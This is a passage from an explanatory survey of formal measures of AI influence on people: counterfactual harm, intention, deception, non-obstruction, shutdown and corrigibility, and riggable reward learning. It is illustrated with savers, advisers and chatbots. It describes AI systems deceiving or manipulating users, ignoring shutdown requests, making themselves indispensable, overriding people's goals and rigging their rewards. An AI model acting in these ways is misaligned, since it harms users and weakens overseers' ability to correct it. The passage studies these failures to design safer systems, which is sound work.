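Treatment 2 harms patients who are allergic to it but would have recovered untreated. If allergy and untreated recovery are independent, this is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of patients. Treatment 1 harms nobody. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, though both treatments save the same number of people.

An average can hide some savers' losses, as with the earlier advert for fund B. Suppose 800 savers see such an advert and all buy the fund, and funds A, B and C are again worth 10, 7 and 2.

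| Savers | Fund without the advert | Change in value | Regret without the advert | Regret with the advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 300 | C | +5 | 8 | 3 |

The losses and the gains both total 1,500, so average regret is 3 with or without the advert. But 500 people are worse off, and the expected harm is 1,500 ÷ 800, or about 1.9 per saver. Unlike the average change in regret, expected harm counts only losses, so one person's gain doesn't cancel another's loss.

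Like regret, harm depends on the presumed reward. If the funds are really worth 2, 7 and 10, the 500 savers gain 5 each and the other 300 lose 3 each. The expected harm is then about 1.1, and different people suffer it.

Measuring harm also requires more causal knowledge than measuring an average effect. Suppose half of savers buy fund A and half buy fund C, and the split is the same with or without an advert. The advert may have changed nobody's choice, in which case its harm is 0, or it may have made every saver switch, in which case half of them lost 8 and the expected harm is 4. A randomised experiment would give the same result in both cases.

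Experiments can still put an upper limit on harm. Without treatment, 50% of patients live, and with either treatment, 20% die. The share who would have lived untreated but die when treated can't exceed either figure, so each treatment's harm is at most 0.2. To find that the harm is 0 for one treatment and 0.1 for the other, we also need to know how the treatments work.

Richens and colleagues prove that any objective calculated only from outcomes can recommend needless harm. If the outcome matters enough to the person, there are two environments with identical outcome statistics and two equally good actions, where one action is more harmful in the first environment and the other is more harmful in the second. The objective ranks the actions the same way in both environments, so it recommends the more harmful action in one of them. Richens and colleagues instead propose subtracting a multiple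 of the harm from the utility, which never favours a needlessly harmful action if the causal model is right.

"Counterfactual Harm" compares penalising harm with ordinary caution about risk. Alice has invested \$80 and expects a return of \$100, with a standard deviation of \$100. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds \$10 to her return for certain, or cancel the investment and return her \$80. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the stake by 20. One that penalises variance never chooses the trade, however large the penalty, and may cancel the investment because it treats the market's fluctuations as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm enough chooses the trade, because the trade can't leave Alice worse off.

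*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies a similar idea to systems that help experts with classification. A system harms an expert if the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with its help. The method looks for settings that keep the expected harm below a limit the user chooses. An expert who would have been wrong alone can't be harmed, so this measure doesn't count people's existing mistakes against the AI, as regret against the ideal does.

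The default action plays the same role here as inaction did for regret, and Richens and colleagues accept that no single default suits every case. A passer-by who doesn't treat a patient does no harm, because the default for a passer-by is to do nothing, but a doctor who withholds the standard treatment does harm, because the default for a doctor is to provide it. Similarly, an AI that says nothing while a saver buys fund B does no harm if the default is silence. But if the saver has paid for advice that would have led them to fund A, the default is to give that advice, and staying silent does a harm of 3.

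Sometimes another harm would have happened anyway. Suppose a saver sees an advert for fund C a minute before an equally effective advert for the same fund from a rival company. Without the first advert, the saver would still have bought C, so the first advert's harm is 0. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one thief robs a victim just before another would have. They solve it by calculating harm along particular routes in the diagram. If we hold the rival's behaviour fixed, and the saver would otherwise have bought B, the first advert's harm is 5. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so an evaluator has to say which one they are measuring.

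### Intention and deception

Harm, like regret, doesn't depend on a system's reasons for choosing a confusing layout for its table of fees. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses such reasons to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been equally willing to take some other action, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

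In symbols, suppose the agent follows policy $\pi$ and could have followed $\hat\pi$. It intends the outcomes of a set of variables $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}],$$

where $U_{Y_\pi}$ is the agent's utility with $Y$ fixed at the values it would have had under $\pi$. No smaller set may satisfy the inequality, which excludes side effects. The full definition also allows the agent to intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others.

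Suppose a system earns commission on fund C and can show savers the fees in a confusing table or a plain one. If savers were certain to misread the fees whichever table they saw, the plain table would earn just as much. The system that chose the confusing table therefore intended the misreading. A system that used the same table because it was the only template available did not intend the misreading, although its savers lose just as much.

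Ward and colleagues prove that their definition of intention has the same graphical test as a control incentive, a chain from the decision through the variable to the utility. The two can still give different results in a particular case. If the gardener were certain to acquire a taste for outrage, the recommender would still do better with outrage posts, which earn 8 clicks, than with gardening posts, which earn 1. By this definition it intends the clicks but not the change in preferences, even though it has a control incentive on them. Suppose the recommender also had milder posts that earn 8 clicks from outraged users but don't change anyone's preferences. If the change were guaranteed, these posts would do just as well as the outrage posts, so the recommender would count as intending the change. Whether an AI intends an outcome under this definition can therefore depend on which alternatives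 the evaluator considers.

An evaluator rarely knows an AI's objective or its model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test, which checks whether the AI changes what it does when the outcome is guaranteed. They told GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, to make a user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, then stopped. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

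The behavioural test can give the wrong answer when guaranteeing the outcome also changes something else. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues think GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or the mention may have made it weigh harmlessness more heavily. They prove that the test matches their main definition only for agents that act optimally under every such change and switch policies only when they gain by it. It's unclear how closely language models fit that description.

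*Deception* also requires a false belief. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) use a definition in which one agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the deceiver does not believe it. Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had seen that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it seen that the statement was false.

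This definition correctly identifies the lie that fund A was about to close. The adviser meant to cause the purchase and did not believe the claim. The saver acted on it, and would have bought fund B if they had known it was false. The definition applies even though the saver's regret fell from 3 to 0. But it does not cover nagging, which needs no false belief, or flattery that leaves the saver's choice unchanged.

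Sahbane and colleagues also tested ways of preventing deception in two small games. In one, a player who is usually strong but sometimes weak always acts strong to deter an opponent from attacking. A path-specific objective that excluded the player's effect on the opponent made the player honest. In the other, one player knows a number and earns points mainly by helping a second player guess it, but occasionally earns more by misleading them. The path-specific objective left the informed player with no reason to communicate, and neither player learned anything. An objective that excludes an AI's influence on people will likewise stop it from learning to teach them.

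Keeping each new policy only if it passed a check for deception produced honest and useful play in both games. The check covered every possible situation, which is feasible in games this small but probably not for a system that talks to millions of people.

Other behaviour is also easily mistaken for deception. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran guessing games and simulated stock trading with two families of language models. Some behaviour looked deceptive but arose without a deceptive mechanism. In other tests, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a deceptive answer, which is better evidence of deception. An evaluator who sees an adviser make a false statement therefore needs to vary the circumstances before concluding that the adviser meant to mislead.

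Evaluators might use the same approach to tell whether an AI expects to do harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that, given a default decision and a measure of how well off people are, evaluators can infer, within limits, how much harm an AI believes its decisions will cause.

### What each measure takes as given

| Measure | The AI's objective | The person's reward | A default | Causal knowledge |
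|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret against the ideal | No | Yes | No | What each choice leads to |
| Change in regret from inaction | No | Yes | Yes | Also what people would have done without the AI |
| Preference drift | No | Inferred from choices | Yes | How preferences change |
| Control incentive | Yes | No | No | Which variables affect which |
| Path-specific objective | Yes | No | Yes | How preferences would develop under the default |
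| Counterfactual harm | No | Yes | Yes | What would have happened to each person |
| Intention | Yes, or tests of behaviour | No | Alternative policies | The AI's own model of the world |
| Deception | Yes, or tests of behaviour | No | Alternative policies | What each side would do if it knew the truth |

Reversing the person's presumed reward can change a finding of regret or counterfactual harm, but it doesn't change a finding of a control incentive, an intention or deception when the AI's objective is commission or clicks. An assistant whose objective is an estimate of what its user wants is different, because the user's reward then enters the analysis through the AI's objective. If that estimate is reversed, a path-specific objective will still remove the assistant's incentive to change the user's preferences, but the assistant will recommend the wrong fund.

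## Comparisons that hold for many possible rewards

An evaluator who is unsure what the saver wants can still compare two outcomes if their order is the same under every plausible reward function. Suppose the evaluator is sure that fund A is best for the saver but doesn't know whether B or C is worse. Funds A, B and C are worth either 10, 7 and 2 or 10, 2 and 7. If an AI moves the saver from B to A, the saver gains 3 or 8, which is an improvement either way. If an advert moves the saver from B to C, the saver either loses 5 or gains 5, and the evaluator can't tell which.

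### Non-obstruction

Turner proposed a general test of this kind in 2020, called *non-obstruction*. The evaluator chooses a set of goals, $\mathcal{S}$, each of them a reward function. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to that set if the person would do at least as well with the AI on as with it off, whichever of the goals they had:

$$V_R^{\mathrm{pol}(R)}(\text{on}) \;\geq\; V_R^{\mathrm{pol}(R)}(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every } R \in \mathcal{S}$$

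Here $\mathrm{pol}$ is the *human policy function*. It maps each goal to the policy the person would follow to pursue it, mistakes included, so changing the goal changes both the person's behaviour and the standard for judging it. Unlike Turner's penalty for changing the best attainable value, non-obstruction depends on what the saver would actually do, so it can detect persuasion.

The table applies the test to the original values of 10, 7 and 2 and the reversed values of 2, 7 and 10. It assumes that the saver would buy fund B without the AI in either case.

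| What the AI does | Purchase under the original values | Purchase under the reversed values | Non-obstructive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B (worth 7) | B (worth 7) | Yes |
| Shows an advert that sells C to anyone | C (worth 2) | C (worth 10) | No |
| Compels the saver to buy A | A (worth 10) | A (worth 2) | No |
| Teaches the saver to compare funds | A (worth 10) | C (worth 10) | Yes |

Regret can't be used to distinguish teaching the saver from compelling them, but non-obstruction can. A saver with the reversed values could use the lessons to find fund C but couldn't escape the compulsion. Turner describes a similar sign of manipulation, in which someone asks an AI for help choosing shoes and ends up with the blue pair whatever they wanted. Armstrong similarly suggests testing how sensitive a person's behaviour is to their reward. Non-obstruction also requires that this sensitivity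 work in the person's favour.

The test concerns what would happen, regardless of the AI's intentions, so a well-meaning AI that accidentally set off a disaster would be obstructive. The set of goals has to exclude some, since any AI obstructs the goal of never switching one on. The result also depends on what would happen if the AI stayed off. If another AI would soon kill the people who left this one off, this one would pass the test even if it killed them first.

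### What the human policy function assumes

The result for the lessons depends on what a saver with reversed values would do, but the real saver has only one set of values. The human policy function is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner, and their Theorem 1 shows that we can infer very little about a person's planner from behaviour alone.

Suppose the saver is perverse and uses what they learn to find the fund that is worst for them. After the lessons, they would buy C if they had the original values, so if they buy A, they must have the reversed values. Under both sets of values, the lessons move them from a fund worth 7 to one worth 2, so teaching is obstructive. Yet the perverse saver with the reversed values buys B without the lessons and A with them, just as an ordinary saver with the original values does.

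Considering many rewards therefore moves the crucial assumption from the reward to the planner. This is probably an improvement, because assuming that people generally use knowledge and money for their own ends seems much less contentious than saying what those ends are. Turner relies on roughly this assumption in suggesting that an AI could make people more capable and then let them take over, which should usually be good unless they are more anti-rational than rational. For example, if an AI gave someone a lot of money and shut itself off, that would help them whether they had a particular goal or its exact opposite.

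Even this example can fail because of ordinary mistakes. A critic of the test imagines someone who wants to minimize some quantity, but whose software has a hidden bug that maximizes it. The more money they have for the project, the worse the result. An AI that knew about the bug would help them more by telling them to wait.

Turner accepts that nobody can work out the real human policy function, and credits Armstrong with observing that avoiding manipulation in the strongest sense requires knowledge of human values. Non-obstruction helps explain why. To leave people better off under many goals, an AI has to know which kinds of persuasion would help them pursue their goals and which would exploit their weaknesses.

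### Small losses and large gains

The critic's main objection is that the test forbids small losses on some goals in return for large gains on others. With twenty goals in the set, an AI that gained 1 on a single goal and changed nothing else would pass, but the test would reject an AI that lost 1 on that goal and gained 10 on each of the other nineteen.

An AI might even have to withhold useful information. Suppose someone has one of two goals but doesn't yet know which. Their current plan is ideal for the first goal but achieves only 40% of what is possible for the second. An AI knows of another plan that is 99% as good for the first goal and much better for the second. Most people would want to hear about it, but telling them would count as obstructive because they would end up slightly worse off if they had the first goal.

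Turner replied that non-obstruction was meant to help us understand why we want AI systems that people can correct, not to be a rule for choosing an AI's policy. The two later agreed that the objection identified a real problem, and Turner suggested allowing a small margin, for example by requiring the AI to preserve at least 98% of the value the person could attain without it.

That margin would permit the better plan. Like relative regret, though, it depends on where the scale starts, so adding 10 to the worth of every fund would change how large a loss it allows.

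Turner's reply seems fair for designing AI systems, but an evaluator measuring influence would be using the inequality as a standard, so the objection still applies. The evaluator could report the gain or loss under each goal instead of a pass or fail. To combine those results into one number, they would have to decide how likely or important each goal is.

### Shutting the AI down

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, restate non-obstruction in causal terms, for an AI that a person can ask to shut down. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It can influence whether a user asks it to stop, and it can ignore the request by opening a new chat window. Let $U$ be the user's utility, and let $U_{S=0}$ be the utility they would have if the chatbot shut down. The chatbot *weakly outperforms shutdown* if

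$$\mathbb{E}[U] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}].$$

(The paper prints ">", but "≥" fits the word "weakly" and the proofs.) The chatbot is non-obstructive if the inequality still holds after each listed change to the user's utility function. Each change is paired with a matching change in the user's behavior, and this pairing replaces Turner's human policy function.

Carey and Everitt prove that two properties determine whether an AI is non-obstructive under every change in a very large family of such changes. An AI is *obedient* if it is certain to shut down when asked. A user is *vigilant* if they ask it to shut down whenever they expect, given what they know, to be better off without it. An AI is non-obstructive under every change that leaves vigilance intact if and only if it is obedient and keeps its user vigilant. A vigilant user will stop an obedient AI whenever continuing would be worse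 for them, whatever they value. Conversely, if the AI sometimes disobeys or the user's vigilance sometimes lapses, some utility function makes that failure arbitrarily bad for the user.

One of Carey and Everitt's chatbots manipulates its user, works out what they really want, and does the opposite of what they ask, but still shuts down whenever it should. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, their expected utility would be −1 with this chatbot and 0 if it shut down. An evaluator who measured regret only under the user's present values might find nothing wrong.

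The test's baseline is shutdown after the AI has already acted, so an AI can pass by first making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prevent this by separately requiring that shutting the AI down not leave the user below a neutral level of expected utility. Even then, the AI may manipulate people about other matters if it does enough good to compensate. For example, it could cure cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power. Carey and Everitt also acknowledge that vigilance is value-laden. To check whether a user is vigilant, an evaluator needs to know the user's utility function, but the test was supposed to work without that knowledge.

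### When every version of a person must approve

Carroll and colleagues propose a similar test in their 2024 model of changing rewards. The set here contains every reward function $R_\theta$ that the person could come to have under some AI policy. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if all of these reward functions rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \;\geq\; EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

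$EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward under $R_\theta$. This test doesn't need a human policy function, because only the reward function changes and the person's possible histories under each policy stay the same.

Doing nothing is always unambiguously desirable, so Carroll and colleagues also require *Pareto efficiency*. A policy is efficient if no other unambiguously desirable policy is at least as good under every reward function and better under at least one. Suppose an AI could negotiate a discount that made fund B worth 1 more to the saver under both the original and the reversed values. Doing nothing would still be unambiguously desirable, but no longer efficient.

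Policies that influence people rarely do at least as well as inaction under every reward function in the set. Under Bob's original outlook, each showing of the conspiracy videos is worth 110 less than doing nothing, so any policy with even a small chance of showing them fails. The converted Bob rates three steps of inaction at −300, the lowest possible score, but inaction still passes because the test compares it only with itself. In general, if inaction is the single best policy under even one reward function in the set, no other policy can pass.

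Inaction can also be the only policy that passes even when it is optimal under none of the reward functions. Suppose an AI can move the saver from fund B to fund A with probability $a$, or to fund C with probability $c$. The expected gain is $3a - 5c$ under the original values and $3c - 5a$ under the reversed ones. A policy passes only if neither gain is negative. The gains add up to $-2(a + c)$, so $a$ and $c$ must both be 0. The AI therefore has to leave the saver in B, although A is better under the original values and C is better under the reversed ones.

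Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no helpful action passes the test, developers may need to reconsider whether to build the system. That seems right for a system whose only option is to show conspiracy videos, but it is harder to accept for a therapy chatbot whose patient is addicted and objects to every step towards recovery. The test also becomes stricter as an AI becomes more persuasive, because an action must be acceptable under every outlook the AI could produce. An action that would help someone can therefore fail because they would object to it if the AI turned them into a fanatic, even if the AI never will.

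### Measuring control over the AI

In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021), Turner leaves rewards out altogether and measures how much a person can change an AI's policy. *Corrigibility* here means that an AI lets people modify it and doesn't manipulate them. The measure uses *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one quantity reveals about another, counted in bits. Let $\pi^H_t$ be the person's policy now and $\pi^{AI}_n$ the AI's policy at a later time $n$. The score is

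$$\max_{p}\; I\left(\pi^H_t;\, \pi^{AI}_n \mid s_t,\, \pi^{AI}_t\right).$$

The score is a maximum over probability distributions $p$ on the policies the person is mentally able to follow, conditional on the current state, $s_t$, and the AI's current policy. If a saver can reliably set an AI adviser to any of four policies, the score is 2 bits. If the adviser disables its settings, or manipulates every saver into choosing the same setting, the score is 0.

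Manipulation lowers the score if it overrides what people would have chosen, but honest persuasion doesn't have to, because people can still ignore it. Turner's toy example, about painting a room red or blue, labels in advance which of the AI's actions override the person's. A commenter points out that real manipulation has no such labels, so an AI would be free to use any kind the designer forgot to list.

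Other objections concern the measure's disregard for what people want. Turner notes that an AI could score highly by doing the opposite of whatever a person specified, or by killing the person just before changing its policy as they had asked. Another commenter imagines a world with $10^{30}$ good policies and $10^{50}$ bad ones. A person would score about 166 bits if they could choose freely among only the bad policies, but about 100 bits if they could choose freely among only the good ones. An AI could also score well by letting people decide how it would act in situations that will never arise.

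It is also hard to say which human policies should count. Suppose an AI locks someone in a box with a computer that gives them complete control over the AI, but only after they enter a password. The score could be high even if the person doesn't know the password, because they are physically able to type it.

Turner replies that the post proposes a way to measure one aspect of corrigibility, not a way to achieve it, and warns that it would be unsafe for a smart AI to maximise the score. One commenter suggests giving more weight to the changes that people care about, but this would require some knowledge of their rewards. The measure is also of little use for investigating adverts, because a fixed advert has no settings for the saver to change and so scores 0 whether it is honest or misleading.

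### The values a person would have if the AI froze

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the probability distribution over a person's values under an AI's policy with the distribution if the AI did nothing. The AI's score falls as the two distributions diverge. This measure doesn't require anyone to decide which values are better, but Harms acknowledges that it therefore discourages an AI from teaching someone the history of philosophy, even if the person would welcome any resulting change of mind.

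The comparison has strange results over long periods. If the AI did nothing, its owner would probably replace it with one that worked, and the replacement might change the owner's values. The original AI would then have a reason to make the same changes itself. A commenter adds that the AI couldn't protect its owner from other manipulators, because they would have succeeded if it had done nothing.

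Harms addresses this by making the comparison much shorter. In this thought experiment, the AI tosses a quantum coin every minute, with a 1 in $10^{30}$ chance that it freezes for that minute. The baseline is what the person would value if the AI had frozen during that minute. Under this baseline, an AI could build its owner a fortress against manipulators on request, since a minute's inactivity would hardly affect the owner's values.

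A short baseline also makes slow influence hard to detect. If an AI moved a preference by a millionth of its possible range each minute, every comparison would show almost no change, but after a year the preference would have moved by more than half its range.

Harms combined this comparison with a measure of the person's power, which turned out to have a worse flaw. The measure uses a randomly chosen set of values to score two situations. In the first, the person's actions express those values, whatever the person really wants. In the second, the person has some other values and acts on them. Power is the first situation's score minus the second's.

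An AI can increase this difference by making the second situation as bad as possible. If it could tell whether people's actions matched their real values, it would score well by ruining the world whenever they matched, which is nearly always. Harms found this error after publication and now recommends discarding the formula.

### What a larger set costs

Adding a reward function to the set can never allow more policies to pass, and usually it allows fewer. If the set in Carroll and colleagues' test contains both $R$ and $-R$, a policy that passes must be at least as good as doing nothing under $R$, but also no better, because $-R$ reverses the comparison. It must therefore have the same value under $R$ as doing nothing.

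If the set contains every possible reward function, it includes those that give 1 for a particular action in a particular state and 0 for everything else. A policy then passes only if each action occurs in each state as often, on average, as it would have if the AI had done nothing. The test therefore rules out influence altogether, so both the tutor and the advert fail.

Non-obstruction can hold for a larger set of goals, since people with different goals can use the same lesson or money in different ways. But an evaluator needs to know how the person would pursue each goal, and can only guess when a goal is unlike any the person has had. With a small set, such as the values that rank fund A first, the evaluator can draw firm conclusions about a real saver, provided they can justify leaving out the other values.

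## When an AI is trained on a reward it can influence

So far, evaluators have used reward functions to judge an AI from the outside. A developer could also train an AI on a measure based on these functions, for example by rewarding it for lowering a person's regret. But an AI can sometimes affect the reward function used to calculate regret, as well as the person's behaviour. It can then improve its score by changing what the person wants, or by changing the evidence about what they want.

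### Installing an easier goal

In the last part of their appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show how a small doubt about the reward can lead an AI to override someone. The person is rational, and the AI can either leave them alone or make them maximise a new reward function, $R^a$. The AI is almost certain that the person's original reward, $\dot R$, would still be the right standard after an override. But it gives a small probability, $\varepsilon$, to the "twisted" reward, under which the installed goal would count instead. If the AI leaves the person alone, the two agree and the person attains $V_{\dot R}^*$. If it overrides them, it expects

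$$\varepsilon V_{R^a}^* + (1-\varepsilon)V_{\dot R}^{\pi^a}.$$

Suppose the person attains 40 if left alone. The AI could install a goal so easy that they would attain 100 by its standard, but only 38 by their original one. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, overriding the person has an expected value of $0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 38 = 41.1$. This is more than 40, so the AI overrides them, even though it assigns a 95% probability to this making them worse off by 2. It would do the same for any $\varepsilon$ above 1/31, or about 3.2%.

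The AI also chooses $R^a$, so it can search for a goal that is very easy to satisfy and barely interferes with the original. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a huge reward outweighs a tiny probability.

The result depends on how the two rewards are scaled. If the easy goal's values were halved, the override would be worth only 38.6. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, a post about robots that help a person while inferring the person's reward, suggests choosing the scales to remove the incentive to override. If the highest attainable value of each reward were 40, the override could never be worth more than $40\varepsilon + 40(1-\varepsilon) = 40$.

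To do this, however, the AI has to recognise that there are two rewards and that it installed one of them. According to the post, a preference for simple explanations probably wouldn't help. An AI that forcibly injected someone with heroin could model them as wanting to stimulate their opioid receptors, which is much simpler than an accurate account of what a person wants.

If the person makes mistakes, the AI gains from an override even when $\varepsilon$ is 0, because taking over their choices brings their regret to 0, as forcibly rewiring them would. Tutoring savers could also bring their regret to 0, but if one saver in ten still buys fund B, with a regret of 3, the expected regret is 0.3. An AI that only minimises regret will therefore take over rather than teach, unless its teaching never fails. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of an argument by Milli and colleagues,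 who held that a robot serving people's preferences shouldn't blindly obey irrational people.

### Choosing which parent to ask

In the appendix, the AI's beliefs about the reward are fixed in advance. Many systems instead learn the reward from people while acting on it, so their actions can affect what they learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this with the example of a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal the parent names. The banker's reward function, $R_B$, is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor's, $R_D$, yields 1.

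Whether the child can manipulate the result depends on how the parents would answer.

| What the child knows about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
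| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy doesn't change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. In the first two rows, this average is $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ whichever parent the child asks. A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine the reward, and the agent's observations are only evidence about those facts. The process in the second row is not uninfluenceable, because if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's goal depends on whom it asks as well as on the parents' opinions.

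An unriggable process can still lead an agent to behave very badly. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance of each reward is 50% whether or not it swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

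Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: for any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward function after every history, if the set of possible environments is large enough. In the second row of the table, they do this by assigning the reward $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ to the case where both parents would say "banker", and $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ to the cases where they disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother considers it equally likely that the father agrees or disagrees, so the expected reward is the average of the two, which is $R_B$, as before.

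Because the expected rewards match, the best policy is the same. The chess process therefore has an uninfluenceable counterpart under which the best policy is still to swap and lose. Even when an agent can't influence the process, the resulting reward may not be sensible.

A riggable process can also lead a learner to choose an action that is worse under every reward it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother yields 9 under the banker's reward and 0 under the doctor's, while asking the father yields 10 and 1. The child still asks the mother, because it then learns the banker's reward and gets 9, whereas asking the father would leave it with the doctor's reward and 1. Asking the mother would fail a test that requires an action to be acceptable under every reward the child might learn.

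Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. For any riggable process, relabelling the reward functions in some way would lead the best policy to make one. A financial adviser trained to satisfy whatever goal a saver states has the same kind of incentive as the child. It could ask a leading question so that the saver states an easy goal, even if the question wasted the saver's time.

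### What the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose to fix the problem by using the reward that the learning process would have reached if the agent had behaved differently. In their example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write that reward itself. If the agent is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written had it stayed switched off, it can still tamper with the envelope, but it learns nothing about that reward by doing so.

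The designer picks a default policy, $\pi$. For each possible environment $\mu$, the probability of a reward function $R$ is then

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi,\mu)\,P(R \mid h,\rho),$$

where $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, $\rho$ is the original learning process, and $\eta_\pi$ is the repaired rule linking environments to rewards. The agent's real actions don't appear in the formula, so the repaired process is uninfluenceable.

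The researchers tested this in a small grid world. The father was one step from the agent, and the mother was two steps away in the other direction. Money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, were each one step away, and every step reduced the reward by 0.1. The agents used Q-learning to learn by trial and error how much each action was worth in each state. The default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treated her answer as correct wherever it actually went.

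| What the parents would say | Standard agent's own estimate of its value | Standard agent's value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, but unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but it walks to her before fetching the money because its reward changes only when it hears her answer. In the second row it avoids asking anyone. Until it asks, it counts each career as 50% likely to be right, so it takes the money and gives itself a score of 4.9. In the third row it asks the father because he is closer. A developer who compared only the agents' own estimates would prefer the standard agent in the second and third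 rows, where it does worse.

The experiment assumes that the mother is right. It therefore shows that the repair removes the reason to distort the answer, but not that the default policy leads to the right reward. If an AI is advising a saver, for example, the default policy might be to stay silent, and the reward would be whatever goal the saver would have stated without advice. If that goal would have come from a misleading advert, the repaired process would still adopt it.

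The repair also solves only half of the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix. It rules out the twisted reward, so installing the easy goal is worth 38 and the AI leaves the rational person alone. But the AI still gains 3 by taking over the choice from a saver who would buy fund B, because fund A is better under the saver's own, uninfluenced reward.

Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore get a great deal right in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

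### Making an AI indifferent

The counterfactual repair is related to an earlier family of methods that alter an AI's reward so that the AI gains nothing by affecting a particular event. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates these methods with a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to people it thinks are old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It also loses 1 if it asks for identification. Humans spot-check its wristband decisions 1% of the time, and it loses 1 if they find a mistake.

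Half the guests are adults, and two thirds of guests look their age. If the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, its expected reward is about 0.50 per guest. The expected reward rises to 0.99 if every guest gets one, so the robot gives everybody a wristband. The methods remove this incentive in different ways.

A *policy counterfactual* makes the reward for serving a drink depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. The robot needn't follow this default policy, which would be a poor one because every check lowers the reward by 1.

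A *causal counterfactual* relies on an event that the robot can't affect. Serving a drink earns or loses the robot 1, depending on the guest's real age, but only if a human has checked the guest. The robot can never be sure that a check hasn't happened, so it always has a reason to judge the guest's age correctly.

*Effective disbelief* makes an AI act as if some event were impossible. If the robot gets a constant reward whenever no human checks a guest, its choices affect its reward only when someone checks, so it behaves as though someone always will.

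*Corrective rewards* apply when the AI changes from one reward function, $R$, to another, $R'$. At the change, the AI receives

$$C = V^*(R) - V(R'),$$

which is the most it could still have expected under the old reward minus what it now expects under the new one. Until then, it plans as if the old reward would last forever. An adviser whose client might switch from wanting growth to wanting safety would have no reason to encourage or prevent the switch.

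Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that these methods work even when nobody fully understands the reward. The methods still rest on assumptions about the reward and about what would have happened otherwise.

| Repair | What it assumes about the reward | What it assumes about the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual learning | The learning process finds the right reward under the default policy | The AI can work out what the process would have found |
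| Policy counterfactual | There is a suitable reward for each outcome of the event | The AI can work out whether the event would have happened under the default |
| Causal counterfactual | There is a suitable reward for each outcome, independent of the event that triggers it | The AI can neither affect the triggering event nor rule it out |
| Effective disbelief | The reward leads to good behaviour if the unwanted event never happens | The AI can't affect that event's probability |
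| Corrective rewards | Both rewards are suitable while they apply | The AI can estimate what it would have earned without the change |

An indifferent AI won't necessarily help people correct a bad reward. Corrective rewards are also unstable, because the AI would expect to lose nothing by deleting the correction.

### Training on users' ratings

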